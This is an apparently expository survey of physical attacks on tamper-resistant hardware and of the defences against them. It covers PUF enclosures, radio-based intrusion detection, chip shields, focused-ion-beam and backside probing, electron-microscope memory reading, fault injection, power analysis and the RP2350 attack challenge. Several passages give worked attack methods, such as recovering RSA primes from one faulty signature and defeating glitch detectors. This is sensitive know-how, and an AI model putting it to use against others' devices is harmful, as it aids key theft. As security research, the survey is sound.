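Immler and colleagues doubted that so small a hole would be useful, partly because the probing needles they looked at had shafts 0.5 millimetres thick. Garb and colleagues, however, put the usual shaft at less than 0.1 millimetres, which would fit. They also think lasers can make holes a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, too small for this mesh to detect reliably. The designers' remaining defence is to make the casing too thick for the needles to reach through, since needles with such thin tips are only a few millimetres long.

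An attacker who wants the code to correct the errors caused by drilling would work at the temperature at which the factory first measured the cover. The code then has no temperature drift to correct, so all of its tolerance can go toward the drill damage.

### Treating the drill as an eavesdropper

One answer is to correct only small errors. In the toy example, a code that allowed each digit to be off by one would accept the warm-day reading but reject the small-hole reading, in which two digits are off by three. Immler and a co-author proposed such codes for these enclosures, according to Garb and colleagues, who wanted a method that also handled the bursts of errors a drill causes and found one in communications theory.

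In 1975 Wyner analysed a sender whose message reaches the intended receiver over one channel and a wiretapper over a noisier one. With the right code, the receiver can read the message while the wiretapper learns almost nothing. Garb and colleagues treat the secret as the message and the intact wrapping as the receiver's channel, where noise and temperature cause errors. The drilled wrapping is the wiretapper's channel, because drilling adds more errors.

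Their code, called a polar code, combines the 128 values into 128 new positions of very unequal quality. Some positions almost always decode correctly, while others are nearly useless. Using 100,000 simulated sets of readings to model the two channels, the team estimated how often each position would fail. In the best design, it used the positions as follows:

- 26 positions are unreliable even with an intact wrapping, so the code sets them to zero.
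- 80 positions are reliable when the wrapping is intact but not after drilling, so they carry the secret.
- 22 positions are reliable in both cases, so the code fills them with random values that are useless to an attacker.

A few quantities describe any design of this type. The number of intervals is q, and d is the highest error rate the designer accepts for a position when the wrapping is intact. The number of positions that meet this limit is nₛ, and n_f is how many of those an attacker can read after drilling. The nominal length of the secret is

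H_secret = nₛ × log₂ q

and H_att is the number of bits the attacker still has to guess. The best design has q = 8, d = 10⁻⁶, nₛ = 102 and n_f = 22, so H_secret is 102 × 3 = 306 bits. Leaving out the 22 random positions, 240 bits remain. The damaged readings still contain hints about many of these, which reduces H_att to 100 bits. Trying 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities would take the ten thousand computers about 4 billion years.

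The designer has to trade reliability against security. Accepting an error rate of 5% per position raises H_att to 163 bits, but the device would often fail to start. A version with 32 intervals and no stored offsets left the attacker only 57 bits to guess, which the same computers could search in about four hours.

At 20°C, the best decoder failed to recover the secret about once in a million attempts. If an operator restarted 100,000 devices every month, about one a year would fail and, unless allowed to try again, erase its secrets. That compares well with the false-alarm rate of battery-powered meshes. The PUF's operating range of +5°C to +35°C is only slightly wider than the +10°C to +35°C of IBM's battery-powered 4765, so its advantage lies mainly in storage and transport.

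The 100-bit figure comes from a simulation based on measurements of real covers, and it applies to damage from drilling. A careful repair would leave fewer errors, so the attacker would have less to guess.

### Attacks on a running device

To compute the key, the chip first takes an accurate reading of the cover, which takes about 0.4 seconds because it averages ten measurements. Once the key is in memory, the enclosure has to detect an intrusion as it happens, as a battery-powered enclosure does. Immler and colleagues' chip repeatedly checks the tracks for cuts and short circuits and measures their capacitances. It raises the alarm if a value moves too far from its start-up reading or changes too quickly. A full sweep of the 128 capacitance differences takes about 38 milliseconds, which is thousands of times slower than the simple mesh circuit in the previous section, although the check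 for cut tracks is quicker.

An attacker may not need to make a hole. *Hacking the "unhackable" chips*, a post on the security blog it4sec, describes a research attack that sends radio waves towards a shielded device and studies the reflections, for instance through the power cable of its adapter. Immler and colleagues' design has shielding and filters on its supply lines, which should make this attack harder, but their experiments concentrated on drilling and X-rays. The X-rays showed the mesh clearly but revealed nothing useful about the key.

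The designers carried out all the drilling attacks described here themselves. They know the weak spots better than anyone, and they were frank about the repaired holes, but they lacked an outsider's incentive and some tools. For example, their laser couldn't cut the cover material, so they never tried patching a hole with a piece of another cover, which an owner with many spare units might well try. The covers were also unfinished, without the hard resin filling or sealed seams of a real product. In 2021 Garb, Obermaier and Ferres still called the design of a complete HSM around such an envelope an open issue. Their proposal, FORTRESS, covers shipping and lets the device create a new key from its wrapping after delivery.

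### A radio fingerprint of the inside of a case

Wrapping a mesh around something as large as a server is awkward, and nobody can reseal an opened mesh. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside the server's metal case. One transmits a signal, which bounces off everything in the case before it reaches the other. The strength of the received signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz serves as a fingerprint of the interior. A needle pushed through the lid reflects some of the waves and changes the fingerprint. After legitimate maintenance, the owner can record a new one.

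If the signal strength at some frequency was a when the system recorded its reference and is b now, the system calculates

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

The value d is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.2 if the strength has halved. The system averages d over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

In an empty metal box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. Detection is harder in a working server because of its fans and changing temperature. Staat and colleagues had a robot repeatedly push a needle 1 millimetre thick 40 millimetres into the case of a 19-inch Dell server for 10 days, while the processors alternated between idling and full load. Before the test, the system took 300 measurements of the undisturbed server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

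With a laboratory instrument as the radio, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes, without false alarms. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. These are good results for a first prototype, but the team guaranteed the absence of false alarms by setting the threshold just high enough to avoid any in the data it had collected. A real product's threshold would have to be set in advance and kept for years.

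The choice of 117 holes also favoured the system, because it left out 53 that the robot could reach but the antennas covered poorly. Detection was also weak within about 10 millimetres of the walls, which could leave the underside of the main circuit board exposed. Staat and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire. They recommend that a third party try to break a finished system.

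Anti-Tamper Radio still needs a battery, like the meshes in the previous section. An earlier talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, *Enclosure-PUF*, proposed using the radio response to protect a secret directly, with no circuit to detect attacks or delete data. This would require showing how much of the response an attacker could not predict, which Staat and colleagues consider far from trivial.

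### Changing the fingerprint at will

The original system has two further weaknesses. It occupies 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, which regulators may not allow. An attacker with an identical machine could also work out how a needle changes the signal, then transmit a second signal that cancels the change.

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) added a panel of 64 small reflectors to the inside of a desktop computer. Each reflector has two settings, so the panel can reshape the radio waves in 2⁶⁴ ways. They tested the system by pushing a 0.3-millimetre needle 20 millimetres into the computer at each of 250 positions.

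With the full 7 gigahertz of bandwidth and no fan running, the system detected every insertion. With only 20 megahertz, about the width of one Wi-Fi channel, it missed 77% of insertions at one of the frequencies tested. The team then searched for panel settings that made the received signal as weak as possible, and the system missed far fewer insertions. The signal is weak when many reflections cancel one another out, and even a thin needle disturbs that cancellation.

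The panel also helped with a running fan. The results below are for a 20-megahertz signal.

| Panel setting | Fan | Threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | off | set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | on | set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | on | set with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Chosen to suppress the fan's effect | on | set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Chosen to suppress the fan's effect | on | set with fan on | 0% | 23% |

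A miss rate of one fifth for insertions and a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per measurement are both still far too high for a device that guards valuable keys. The team got better results with wider signals.

Keeping the panel's setting random and secret defends against the cancelling signal, because an attacker who doesn't know the setting can only transmit a signal that is right on average. With this defence and a 320-megahertz signal, fewer than 10% of insertions went undetected, even though the team let the simulated attacker feed the signal straight into the receiver. Copying the machine is no longer enough for an attacker, but the defender must now protect the setting as well.

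Shaygan Tabar and colleagues did not repeat the 10-day test and leave long-term stability to future work. They mention that Awal and colleagues have since built a similar system with antennas in a computer case.

### A mesh that spins

*Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) proposes an "inertial HSM", which spins its mesh at high speed. The spinning makes a fairly coarse mesh sufficient, whereas other designers make their meshes finer to catch smaller tools. According to Staat and colleagues, the design turns at more than 500 revolutions a minute.

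At that speed, a point 5 centimetres from the axis moves at 2.6 metres a second and completes a turn every 0.12 seconds. An attacker can't hold a drill or a soldering iron against it. They would have to mount their tools on something that spins in step with the mesh, or stop the mesh without setting off the alarm.

Stopping it unnoticed is difficult. In an earlier paper, *Tech Report* (2021), Götte and Scheuermann explain that ordinary motion-sensing chips can monitor the rotation. A sensor at distance r from the axis feels an acceleration of

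a = ω² × r

where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. In the example above, that is about 14 times the acceleration of gravity. At half the speed it would be only 3.5 times, a change that a cheap sensor can hardly miss.

The drawback is that a motor must run for as long as the device holds keys, including during delivery. The device couldn't easily distinguish a worn bearing from an attack, and a coin cell that can power a monitoring circuit for ten years would run a motor for far less time.

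## Shields on the chip and the tools that get through them

Most tamper-resistant devices are single chips, with no room for a wrapping and usually no battery, so their makers have to build any protection into a few thin layers of silicon, glass and metal. For a long time, attackers mainly wanted to touch one of the wires inside.

### What a single wire gives away

A processor exchanges data with its memory over a bus, a set of parallel wires that carry one bit each. The keys may lie anywhere in the memory, but they cross the bus when the processor uses them, so attackers put their needles on its wires. According to *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999), a smartcard's bus usually had more than 20 data and address lines. Few people could hold that many needles in place, so attackers used two to four, repeated the same transaction and combined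 the recordings.

Often one line is enough. Suppose, as an illustration, that a simple 8-bit processor encrypts messages with AES, a standard cipher, and a 128-bit key. Early in the calculation, the processor combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key and looks up the result in a public table. The answer crosses the bus, and the attacker sees one of its eight bits. For each of the 256 possible values of the key byte, the attacker can work out what that bit should have been. About half of the wrong values fail the test each time. After n encryptions of different known messages, the expected number of wrong values left is about

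255 / 2ⁿ

The expected number of wrong guesses for a key byte that still fit the recordings falls below 1 after 8 encryptions and is about 0.0002 after 20. Each encryption gives one bit for checking guesses of each of the 16 key bytes, so the same 20 recordings reveal the whole key. A chip can prevent this simple attack by masking, which means disguising the intermediate values with random numbers.

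### Small size and obscurity

Early smartcards had little protection beyond the small size of their features, a blob of epoxy and a thin layer of glass. Anderson and Kuhn used $30 of pharmacy supplies to expose a smartcard chip and leave it working. The next tool was a probing station, a microscope with arms that position fine needles on a chip. In 1999 a new one cost tens of thousands of dollars, but Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient buyer could assemble one from second-hand parts for under $10,000. The needle tips were less than 0.1 micrometres wide, narrower than the 0.5 to 1 micrometre features on most smartcards.

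Obscurity added little protection. Some makers scrambled the order of the bus wires, but the scrambling was usually simple enough to see under a microscope. With image-processing software, Kömmerling and Kuhn could reconstruct large parts of a processor in a few days. Some cards computed a checksum of their memory at every start, a software precaution that helped attackers because it sent the entire contents past their probing needles.

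Pay-television companies then gave each card several keys and used only the current ones, so the others never appeared on the bus. Kömmerling defeated this by damaging the circuit that lets a program jump from one place to another. The processor then stepped through its memory in order and put all of its contents on the bus. Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance* explains that this attack could be done with a single needle.

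### From one sensor line to many

In 1995 the chipmaker STM added a sensor line that zigzagged across the top metal layer, between lines connected to ground. If the chip detected a break or short circuit in this line when it was switched on, it overwrote its keys. An attacker could sometimes defeat the sensor by using a needle to hold the line at its normal voltage, though Anderson calls this method fragile.

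Kömmerling and Kuhn found surprising mistakes in commercial meshes. On one chip, the bus continued for several micrometres beyond the edge of the mesh, where anyone with a probing station could reach it. Some mesh lines were connected at only one end, so an attacker could cut them without consequences. The worst flaw was that a breach only set a warning flag and left the erasure to the card's software. That software could not erase anything if the attacker had already stopped the processor from following a program.

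Other makers ran changing signals through several lines. In this design, which *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) calls an active shield, one circuit sends a pattern through the lines and another checks what arrives. A needle held at a constant voltage no longer defeats the shield, so an attacker who cuts the lines has to reconnect them.

An attacker can get through the mesh with a focused ion beam (FIB), which has a useful resolution below 10 nanometres. Kömmerling and Kuhn reported in 1999 that a FIB rented for a few hundred dollars an hour, and the price later fell to about $100. The attacker can cut a window in the mesh and lay new metal around it to reconnect the cut lines, or drill between two mesh lines and bring the signal up to a small metal pad, where an ordinary needle can reach it.

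The second method depends on how narrow a hole can be at a given depth. Kömmerling and Kuhn's FIB could drill holes up to 12 times deeper than they were wide. A hole about 0.33 micrometres wide could therefore reach a wire 4 micrometres below the surface, and it would fit easily through a 1-micrometre gap in a mesh. At the milling speed they quote, a 0.1-nanoamp beam would drill this hole in roughly 14 seconds. Finding the right place to drill is likely to take far longer.

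*Defense-in-Depth* points out that an attacker can also use the FIB to edit the circuit that controls the shield. An alternative is to measure an electrical property of the protected wires, such as their capacitance, which changes when a needle touches them. This is difficult to extend to many wires, and normal variation between chips makes it hard to set the alarm threshold.

### Why a shield needs power

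A smartcard gets its power from the card reader, so its shield can't detect tampering while the card is unpowered. An attacker can spend days cutting and reconnecting lines, then switch the chip on once the shield will pass its test. Kömmerling and Kuhn saw no really effective short-term protection against careful work with a focused ion beam, because erasing keys in response to tampering needs a continuous power supply, which a card has no room for.

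Even with the power on, the alarm may fail to erase anything. Smartcards usually keep their keys in EEPROM, a memory that holds its contents without power and needs a fairly high voltage to erase. Anderson and Kuhn note that an attacker can find and destroy the components that generate this voltage, then study the chip without the risk that its contents will be erased.

A live shield runs on a battery and protects keys held in SRAM, like the enclosures described earlier. The DS5002FPM, a version of the processor that Kuhn attacked, worked this way. An attacker had to avoid triggering the shield throughout the work, and one mistake could erase the keys. This makes an attack much harder, but Skorobogatov uncovered a Digipass chip while it was running, which suggests that attacking a live chip is possible, although the Digipass chip had no mesh.

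### Encrypted buses and hard coatings

Encryption is meant to make the signals on a bus useless to anyone without the key. The DS5002FP encrypted everything it stored in external memory, but Kuhn extracted the contents without breaking the cipher. He fed the processor guesses at encrypted instructions until one had a visible effect on its output. At 300 guesses a second, the first search of 65,536 combinations took less than four minutes. Each further address typically needed fewer than 2,500 guesses, or about 8 seconds. Kuhn could soon encrypt a short program that made the processor output all its memory. The shield added to the DS5002FPM would not have stopped this attack, because it didn't require opening the chip.

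The chip was weak because it encrypted data one byte at a time, which left only 256 possibilities for each byte. Anderson explains that the same search would not work on the iPhone 5c, which appears to encrypt much larger blocks. Encryption inside a chip still needs careful design. In 2017 Skorobogatov worked out the memory encryption of a chip used in cars by injecting wrong instructions into its bus.

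Hard coatings of silicon carbide or boron nitride slow down a FIB operator, who has to work gently because electrical charge from the beam can build up and damage the chip. The US military used coatings that tended to destroy the silicon underneath when removed, but these were not generally available in 1996. Like the shields, coatings on the front of the chip don't stop an attacker from trying the back.

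### Through the back of the chip

A chip's transistors lie near one face of a slice of silicon, under several layers of wiring. A shield on top of the wiring protects that face. From the back, only silicon separates the attacker from the transistors, and it is transparent to infrared light, which helps the attacker find the target. Kömmerling and Kuhn warned designers in 1999 that a FIB operator could polish a chip from behind and make contact with individual transistors. They thought pirates had probably not done it yet.

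Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues (2013) presented the method at a leading academic security conference in *Breaking and entering through the silicon*. According to the Chaos Computer Club's (2013) announcement of a talk that December, an attacker with access from the back of the chip could, "with comparably little effort", change the fuses that record its security settings and probe wires or even single transistors. The announcement added that chipmakers could do little to prevent this.

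Smaller transistors leave less room for the hole. Covic, Shi and colleagues, in *Contact-to-Silicide Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits and Countermeasures* (2019), modelled an attacker who wants to probe two neighbouring transistors from behind without connecting them by accident. The attacker first thins the silicon to 100 nanometres, then drills a tapering hole to each transistor. The width of the hole at the top is

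w = b + D / r

where b is its width at the bottom, D its depth and r the FIB's aspect ratio, meaning how many times deeper than wide it can drill. For the generation of chips that the industry calls 14 nanometres, b is 24 nanometres. A FIB with an aspect ratio of 5 then makes a hole 24 + 100 / 5 = 44 nanometres wide, just under the limit of 46. The table compares the limit with the width of the hole for several generations and machines.

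| Chip generation | Widest hole that fits | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 8 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 46 nm | 57.3 nm | 44 nm | 36.5 nm | 34 nm |
| 10 nm | 32 nm | 51.3 nm | 38 nm | 30.5 nm | 28 nm |
| 7 nm | 18 nm | 45.3 nm | 32 nm | 23.5 nm | 22 nm |

None of the machines could probe two of the smallest neighbouring transistors on a 7-nanometre chip. But many transistors are larger, with several parallel channels called fins. At 7 nanometres, two to four fins would give the attacker enough room, depending on the machine. An attacker who needs only one bus line also has more freedom than the model allows. However, Covic and colleagues calculated these limits from geometry and did not demonstrate the attack on a chip. Keeping such a thin piece of silicon working may be harder than drilling the hole.

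They also proposed a shield for the back, connected to the front by about 518,000 vertical wires on a chip of 322 square millimetres. Each wire is 10 micrometres wide and sits in its own square of 25 by 25 micrometres, so the wires take up 10² / 25², or 16%, of the area. An attacker who wanted to thin the chip would have to remove the shield, then rebuild it in a clean room with matching electrical properties. The design is promising, but its reliability and rate of false alarms still need testing.

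### Reading memory with an electron microscope

In 1999 Kömmerling and Kuhn considered it impractical to read stored data directly from most memory cells. A cell in EEPROM or flash memory stores a bit as the presence or absence of a few hundred electrons, and an electron microscope fires billions of electrons. But in 2016 Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods did it through the back of the chip. Anderson reports that such equipment can read the 256K of memory in a typical security chip with perhaps half a dozen errors.

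The method even works on a dead chip. Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026), in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, recovered the crash record from the airbag controller of a Mercedes-Benz van. A power surge had melted wires in the controller's memory chip and evaporated some of the silicon. The researchers first practised on blank chips of the same model, programming two with test data to learn how the bits were arranged. They then removed the silicon from the back of the damaged chip and imaged its memory cells. The chip stored 6 check bits with every 32 bits of data, and the recovered data had no errors in any of the 4,096 groups.

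The equipment cost more than several hundred thousand euros, and the work required specialist training. The chip was a fairly easy target in some respects, because it had only 16 kilobytes of memory and features of 130 nanometres. Skorobogatov and Vertal expect smaller features to need better preparation and imaging, and larger memories to need automation.

The chip had no power, and in that state no shield or sensor can respond and there is no bus traffic to protect. Skorobogatov and Vertal state that encryption would not stop the recovery either, but their data were unencrypted. An image of encrypted memory gives only encrypted data, so the attacker would still need the key.

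That makes it crucial where the key is stored. If it is in the same memory, the microscope can read it too. Some chips, including those in recent iPhones, keep a key in tiny fuses, which an attacker can read by stripping the chip layer by layer. Anderson thinks this attack is of limited interest when every device has a different key, because it destroys the device. But an owner who wants to forge attestation signatures needs only the key, not a working chip. A PUF inside the chip is a better defence here because the key exists only while the chip is running, so the attacker has to get a needle or some other probe into a working chip.

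Newer types of memory may be harder for an attacker to read. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) describes a magnetic type whose data layer lies deep in the chip, where it is difficult to probe without damage. An attacker who doesn't mind damage could still cut through the chip or strip away the layers above.

### Smaller features against better tools

Mechanical probing has become steadily harder as chip features have shrunk, and the growing number of transistors makes the target harder to find. Anderson reports that Chinese firms charged about 30 cents per gate, the basic unit of a logic circuit, to reverse-engineer a chip. At that rate, reverse-engineering a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates would cost $30,000. A processor with a billion gates would cost $300 million, so an attacker would have to find the few circuits that matter. *Physical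 Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices*, a 2021 survey, found that invasive methods of causing errors had worked on simpler chips but had shown little public success against the main processors in phones.

Stacking several chips, or dies, in one package may also help. A die in the middle has no exposed face, and removing its neighbour may cut off its power. But the connections between dies could give attackers a new target. In an early pay-television card with a separate cryptographic chip, pirates tapped the wire between the two chips. Stacking also puts other electronics close to the secret, and *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) deals with side channels between neighbouring dies.

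*CSCO* (2026) describes newer designs that move power wiring, and sometimes the clock signals that keep the chip in step, to the back of the chip. This metal should block an attacker's view and make drilling riskier, since cutting a power line might stop the circuit. Nothing monitors the metal for damage, though, so it isn't a shield. Clock or data lines on the back might even be easier to reach than before.

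Chipmakers need to find faults in every new generation of chips, so someone has to build tools for looking inside them. Anderson observed in 2020 that most security chips still had features of about 100 nanometres, while makers of test equipment were aiming to support 9 nanometres. Attackers don't have to buy these machines. In *post silicon lab services*, Synopsys advertises FIB editing and the probing of internal signals. A specialist at TU Berlin, writing in a magazine from ASM International, a professional society for materials engineers, warned that attackers could also get access to such tools through universities, and said his own laboratory watched closely who used its tools.

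The cost per device can also fall sharply after the first success. *On the Impact of Automating the IC Analysis Process* notes that an attacker can spread the cost of analysis over many devices and reduce it through automation. But Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering in *SoK* and concluded that people would still have to correct the software's reading of chip images. Programs trained on one chip often do badly on another.

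Little is public about physical attacks on the most advanced chips. In Karadağ and colleagues' review, the papers on reading circuits from chips mostly covered chips with features between 180 and 28 nanometres, made with processes introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered FinFETs, finned transistors introduced around 2012. None covered their successors, gate-all-around transistors, which reached production around 2022.

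This gap is some reassurance about attackers with the resources of a university group. It is much weaker evidence about governments and large chip companies, which can afford the multi-million-dollar equipment and have little reason to publish. Reading one key also takes less work than reconstructing a whole circuit, so a chip that nobody has fully mapped may still be vulnerable to someone who knows where to look.

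## Attacks through faults and emissions, and the sensors against them

An attacker can also get past a chip's protection without touching its wires. One way is fault injection, which briefly disturbs the chip so that it makes an error. Another is side-channel analysis, which measures information that leaks through the chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. Neither needs a focused ion beam, and hobbyists can afford the cheaper equipment.

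### One disturbance during a signature check

Secure boot works only if the chip refuses every program with a wrong signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a proposal for enforcing rules on AI chips, describes the most common physical attack on secure boot. The attacker replaces the stored program, then disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature. If the chip is not protected against this, the check can wrongly pass.

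The attack is possible because a long calculation ends in a few simple instructions. In TROPIC01, a security chip from Tropic Square with a mostly public design, the last step compares two numbers. If they match, the processor jumps to the instructions that record a success. Otherwise, it records a failure and jumps past those instructions. A disturbance that makes the processor skip this second jump would cause it to run the success instructions.

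*Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, a June 2026 report by Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the wallet maker Ledger, describes an attack on this check. One well-timed laser pulse to the exposed back of the chip made it accept an invalid signature. The team could repeat the effect but doesn't know whether the pulse skipped an instruction or corrupted data. The chip checks the program again at every start, so the team needed a second pulse to run its own program. Achieving both faults took about an hour on average.

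Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* lists four ways to cause such errors: a brief change in the supply voltage, false pulses on the clock signal, an electromagnetic pulse and a focused laser. Changes to the voltage or clock affect much of the chip at once. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil affects a smaller area. A laser can hit a spot a few micrometres wide, but the attacker first has to expose the silicon.

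### What one wrong signature gives away

Faults can also reveal keys. In RSA, a common signature method, the public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who finds p or q can work out the private key. To save time, many chips calculate each signature in two halves, one with p and one with q, then combine them.

Suppose p is 5 and q is 11, so N is 55. In this toy system, a signature is valid if dividing its cube by 55 leaves the message as the remainder. For the message 7, the half for p is 3 and the half for q is 6. The chip combines them into 28, the only number below 55 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 6 when divided by 11. This signature is valid because 28³ is 21,952, which leaves 7 when divided by 55.

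Now a fault changes the second half from 6 to 2, and the chip outputs 13 instead. Dividing 13³ = 2,197 by 55 leaves a remainder of 52, which differs from the message by 45. This difference is a multiple of 5 because the half for p was correct, but not a multiple of 11 because the half for q was wrong. The largest number that divides both 45 and 55 is therefore 5, so the attacker has found p.

Real primes have hundreds of digits, but an ordinary computer can still find the common divisor almost instantly. One faulty signature on a known message is enough, and almost any error in one half of the calculation works. The chip can defend against this by checking each signature before releasing it. TROPIC01's signing program does this, and makes the final comparison twice in case a fault disrupts one. The routine that checks signatures at start-up made the comparison only once.

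### Recovering a key from power measurements

A chip's transistors draw current when they switch, so its power use depends slightly on the data it is handling. In 1998 Kocher, Jaffe and Jun presented differential power analysis, which recovers keys from differences too small to see in a single measurement. Brkić, in *Power Analysis Attacks 101*, sets out the steps:

1. The attacker records the chip's power use during many encryptions of different known messages. Each recording is called a trace.
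2. They guess one byte of the key and use the guess to predict one bit inside each encryption.
3. They sort the traces into two groups, those where the predicted bit is 1 and those where it is 0, and subtract one group's average from the other's.
4. They repeat this for the other 255 possible values of the byte.

If the guess is right, the averages differ when the chip handles that bit. If it is wrong, the sorting is close to random and the difference mostly disappears. The same logic applies to a needle on one bus line, except that the needle picks up the bit directly, while the bit's effect on the power trace is hidden by noise.

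The noise determines how many traces the attacker needs. Let δ be the change in power that the bit causes and σ the standard deviation of the noise in one trace. With N traces in two equal groups, the random error in the difference between the averages is 2σ / √N. For the true difference to be z times as large as this error, the attacker needs

N = 4z²σ² / δ² = z² / SNR

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is δ² / 4σ². It compares the variance that the bit causes with the variance of the noise.

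If the noise is 10 times as large as the signal δ, the SNR is 0.0025. With z = 4.5, the attacker needs 8,100 traces. Doubling the noise raises this to 32,400. At 100 encryptions a second, collecting the traces then takes about five and a half minutes instead of 81 seconds. Filters and shielding therefore help, but they have to weaken the signal a great deal to stop an owner who can leave the equipment running for weeks.

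Laboratories use a similar calculation to test for leaks. In *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, Waszkiewicz (2026) compared traces from fixed and random messages on a reprogrammable chip with no special protection. With 20,000 traces and a threshold of 4.5, the test found 84 leaking points in the power measurements and 10 in the electromagnetic ones. By the formula above, a test of that size would detect leaks with an SNR down to roughly 0.001 and could miss weaker ones. A failed test shows that the measurements depend on the data, but not that anyone can extract the key.

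In masking, the chip splits a sensitive bit into two or more random parts that combine to give the bit. With two parts, a 1 becomes either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. Any one part is useless alone, so the attacker has to combine noisy measurements of them all. With d parts, the number of traces the attacker needs is roughly proportional to 1 / SNRᵈ. In the example above, two parts would raise that number from 8,100 to about 3 million. This assumes that the parts leak separately. If they follow each other over the same wire, the change in the wire's voltage can reveal their combination.

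### Matching defences to threats

Chip designers combine several defences, because each leaves something open.

| Threat | Defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change in supply voltage | Voltage sensors | Unmonitored supply pins and very brief changes |
| False clock pulses | Clock sensors, or a clock generated inside the chip | Faults caused by other means |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Glitch sensors at several places on the chip | The areas between them |
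| Laser pulse | Light sensors | Spots where a pulse causes a fault without reaching a sensor |
| Heat or cold | Temperature sensors | Anything within the permitted range |
| Skipped or corrupted step | Duplicated computation | Two faults, or one in a step that runs only once |
| Precisely timed fault | Random delays | Repeated attempts, and delays that show up in emissions |
| Power or electromagnetic measurements | Masking | Many more traces, or a mask that is too short |

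Duplicated computation protects best when single faults rarely succeed. If one fault succeeds with probability p, two independent faults succeed with probability p², which is tiny if p is one in a million but 81% if p is 90%. Tropic Square had this problem with its proposed fix for TROPIC01, which switched off the mode in which the chip accepts new programs so that an attacker would need an extra fault to get back into it. Ledger Donjon found that the extra fault worked almost 90% of the time and could be retried many times a second, so the whole attack still took less than an hour. Light sensors didn't stop it either, because pulses at some positions caused the fault without setting off an alarm.

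Random delays make it harder to time a fault, and they blur power measurements. If a chip handles a bit at any of 10 equally likely moments, the signal at each moment shrinks to a tenth, and the attacker may need 100 times as many traces. However, an attacker who can recognise the delay in each trace can realign the traces.

Repairs can fall short, as they did with one family of Microchip chips. Hériveaux (2020), in *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, studied the ATECC508A, which had voltage sensors and a metal shield but no protection against lasers. One laser fault broke it, while its successor took two. Microchip then revised the chip again, and Hériveaux (2022), in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, presented three more vulnerabilities. Every version used the same silicon with a different built-in program, so a weakness in the memory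 remained.

### The RP2350 challenge

Chipmakers rarely invite outsiders to attack a new chip, so the public seldom learns how well its defences work. Raspberry Pi, the British computer company, invited attacks on its RP2350, a general-purpose chip that costs about a dollar. The chip has secure boot, four glitch detectors and a circuit that adds random delays and double-checks important results. In August 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the chip's permanent memory. Nobody succeeded within a month, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

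In *Security through transparency*, Raspberry Pi announced four successful entries in January 2025 and paid the full $20,000 for each. It also described an attack by Hextree, a team it had hired to test the chip. The contestants later published a paper together, and its appendix, *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), lists the type of equipment each attack needs.

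| Attacker | Method | Equipment and preparation | Result | Fixed in next revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Brief loss of power to the permanent memory | Voltage equipment, modified chip | Restored debugging access and read the secret | Yes |
| Muench | Voltage dip | Voltage equipment, ordinary chip | Ran an unsigned program | Yes |
| Courdesses | Laser pulse | Laser rig, chip ground open | Ran an unsigned program | Yes |
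| IOActive | Imaging of the memory | Focused ion beam | Read bits in combined pairs | No |
| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | Electromagnetic pulse equipment, ordinary chip | Read protected memory | Yes |

The voltage attacks needed the cheapest equipment. IOActive, a security company, built a voltage tool around a Raspberry Pi Pico, a board that costs a few dollars. Lasers used to be much more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* puts the best commercial systems at up to $150,000 and cheaper but effective ones at $10,000, and reports on a design for about $500. Courdesses based his rig on a 3D-printable microscope stage, according to Hackaday's *All the Attacks on the RP2350* (2025). He shares the manufacturing files in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025), which he posted under the name courk. The work still took skill and time,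 and Muench called his entry a multi-month project with many dead ends.

The Pico 2's glitch detectors worked well at their highest sensitivity against voltage dips, the attack they were built for. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* describes tests at each sensitivity setting. With the detectors effectively off, up to 14% of dips altered the test program. At the third of four settings, almost 7% altered it undetected, and at the highest, about one in 625,000 did.

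At 30 attempts a second, one success would take just under six hours. But IOActive had a perfect timing signal and a test program that constantly repeated the vulnerable step, and it thinks a real attack by this method could take several months. At the same rates, an attacker who needed two such faults in a row would take about 400 years on average.

The successful attackers found ways around the detectors. Cullen's attack used a supply pin that the detectors didn't monitor. Muench's worked during a stage when the chip runs on a slower clock than the detectors were calibrated for (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025, *Security through Transparency*). Laser and electromagnetic pulses can affect one small area of the chip, away from the detectors. Hextree could therefore cause two faults fairly reliably, so defenders can't rely on the 400-year figure against electromagnetic pulses. Hextree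 also found that side-channel measurements could reveal the random delays.

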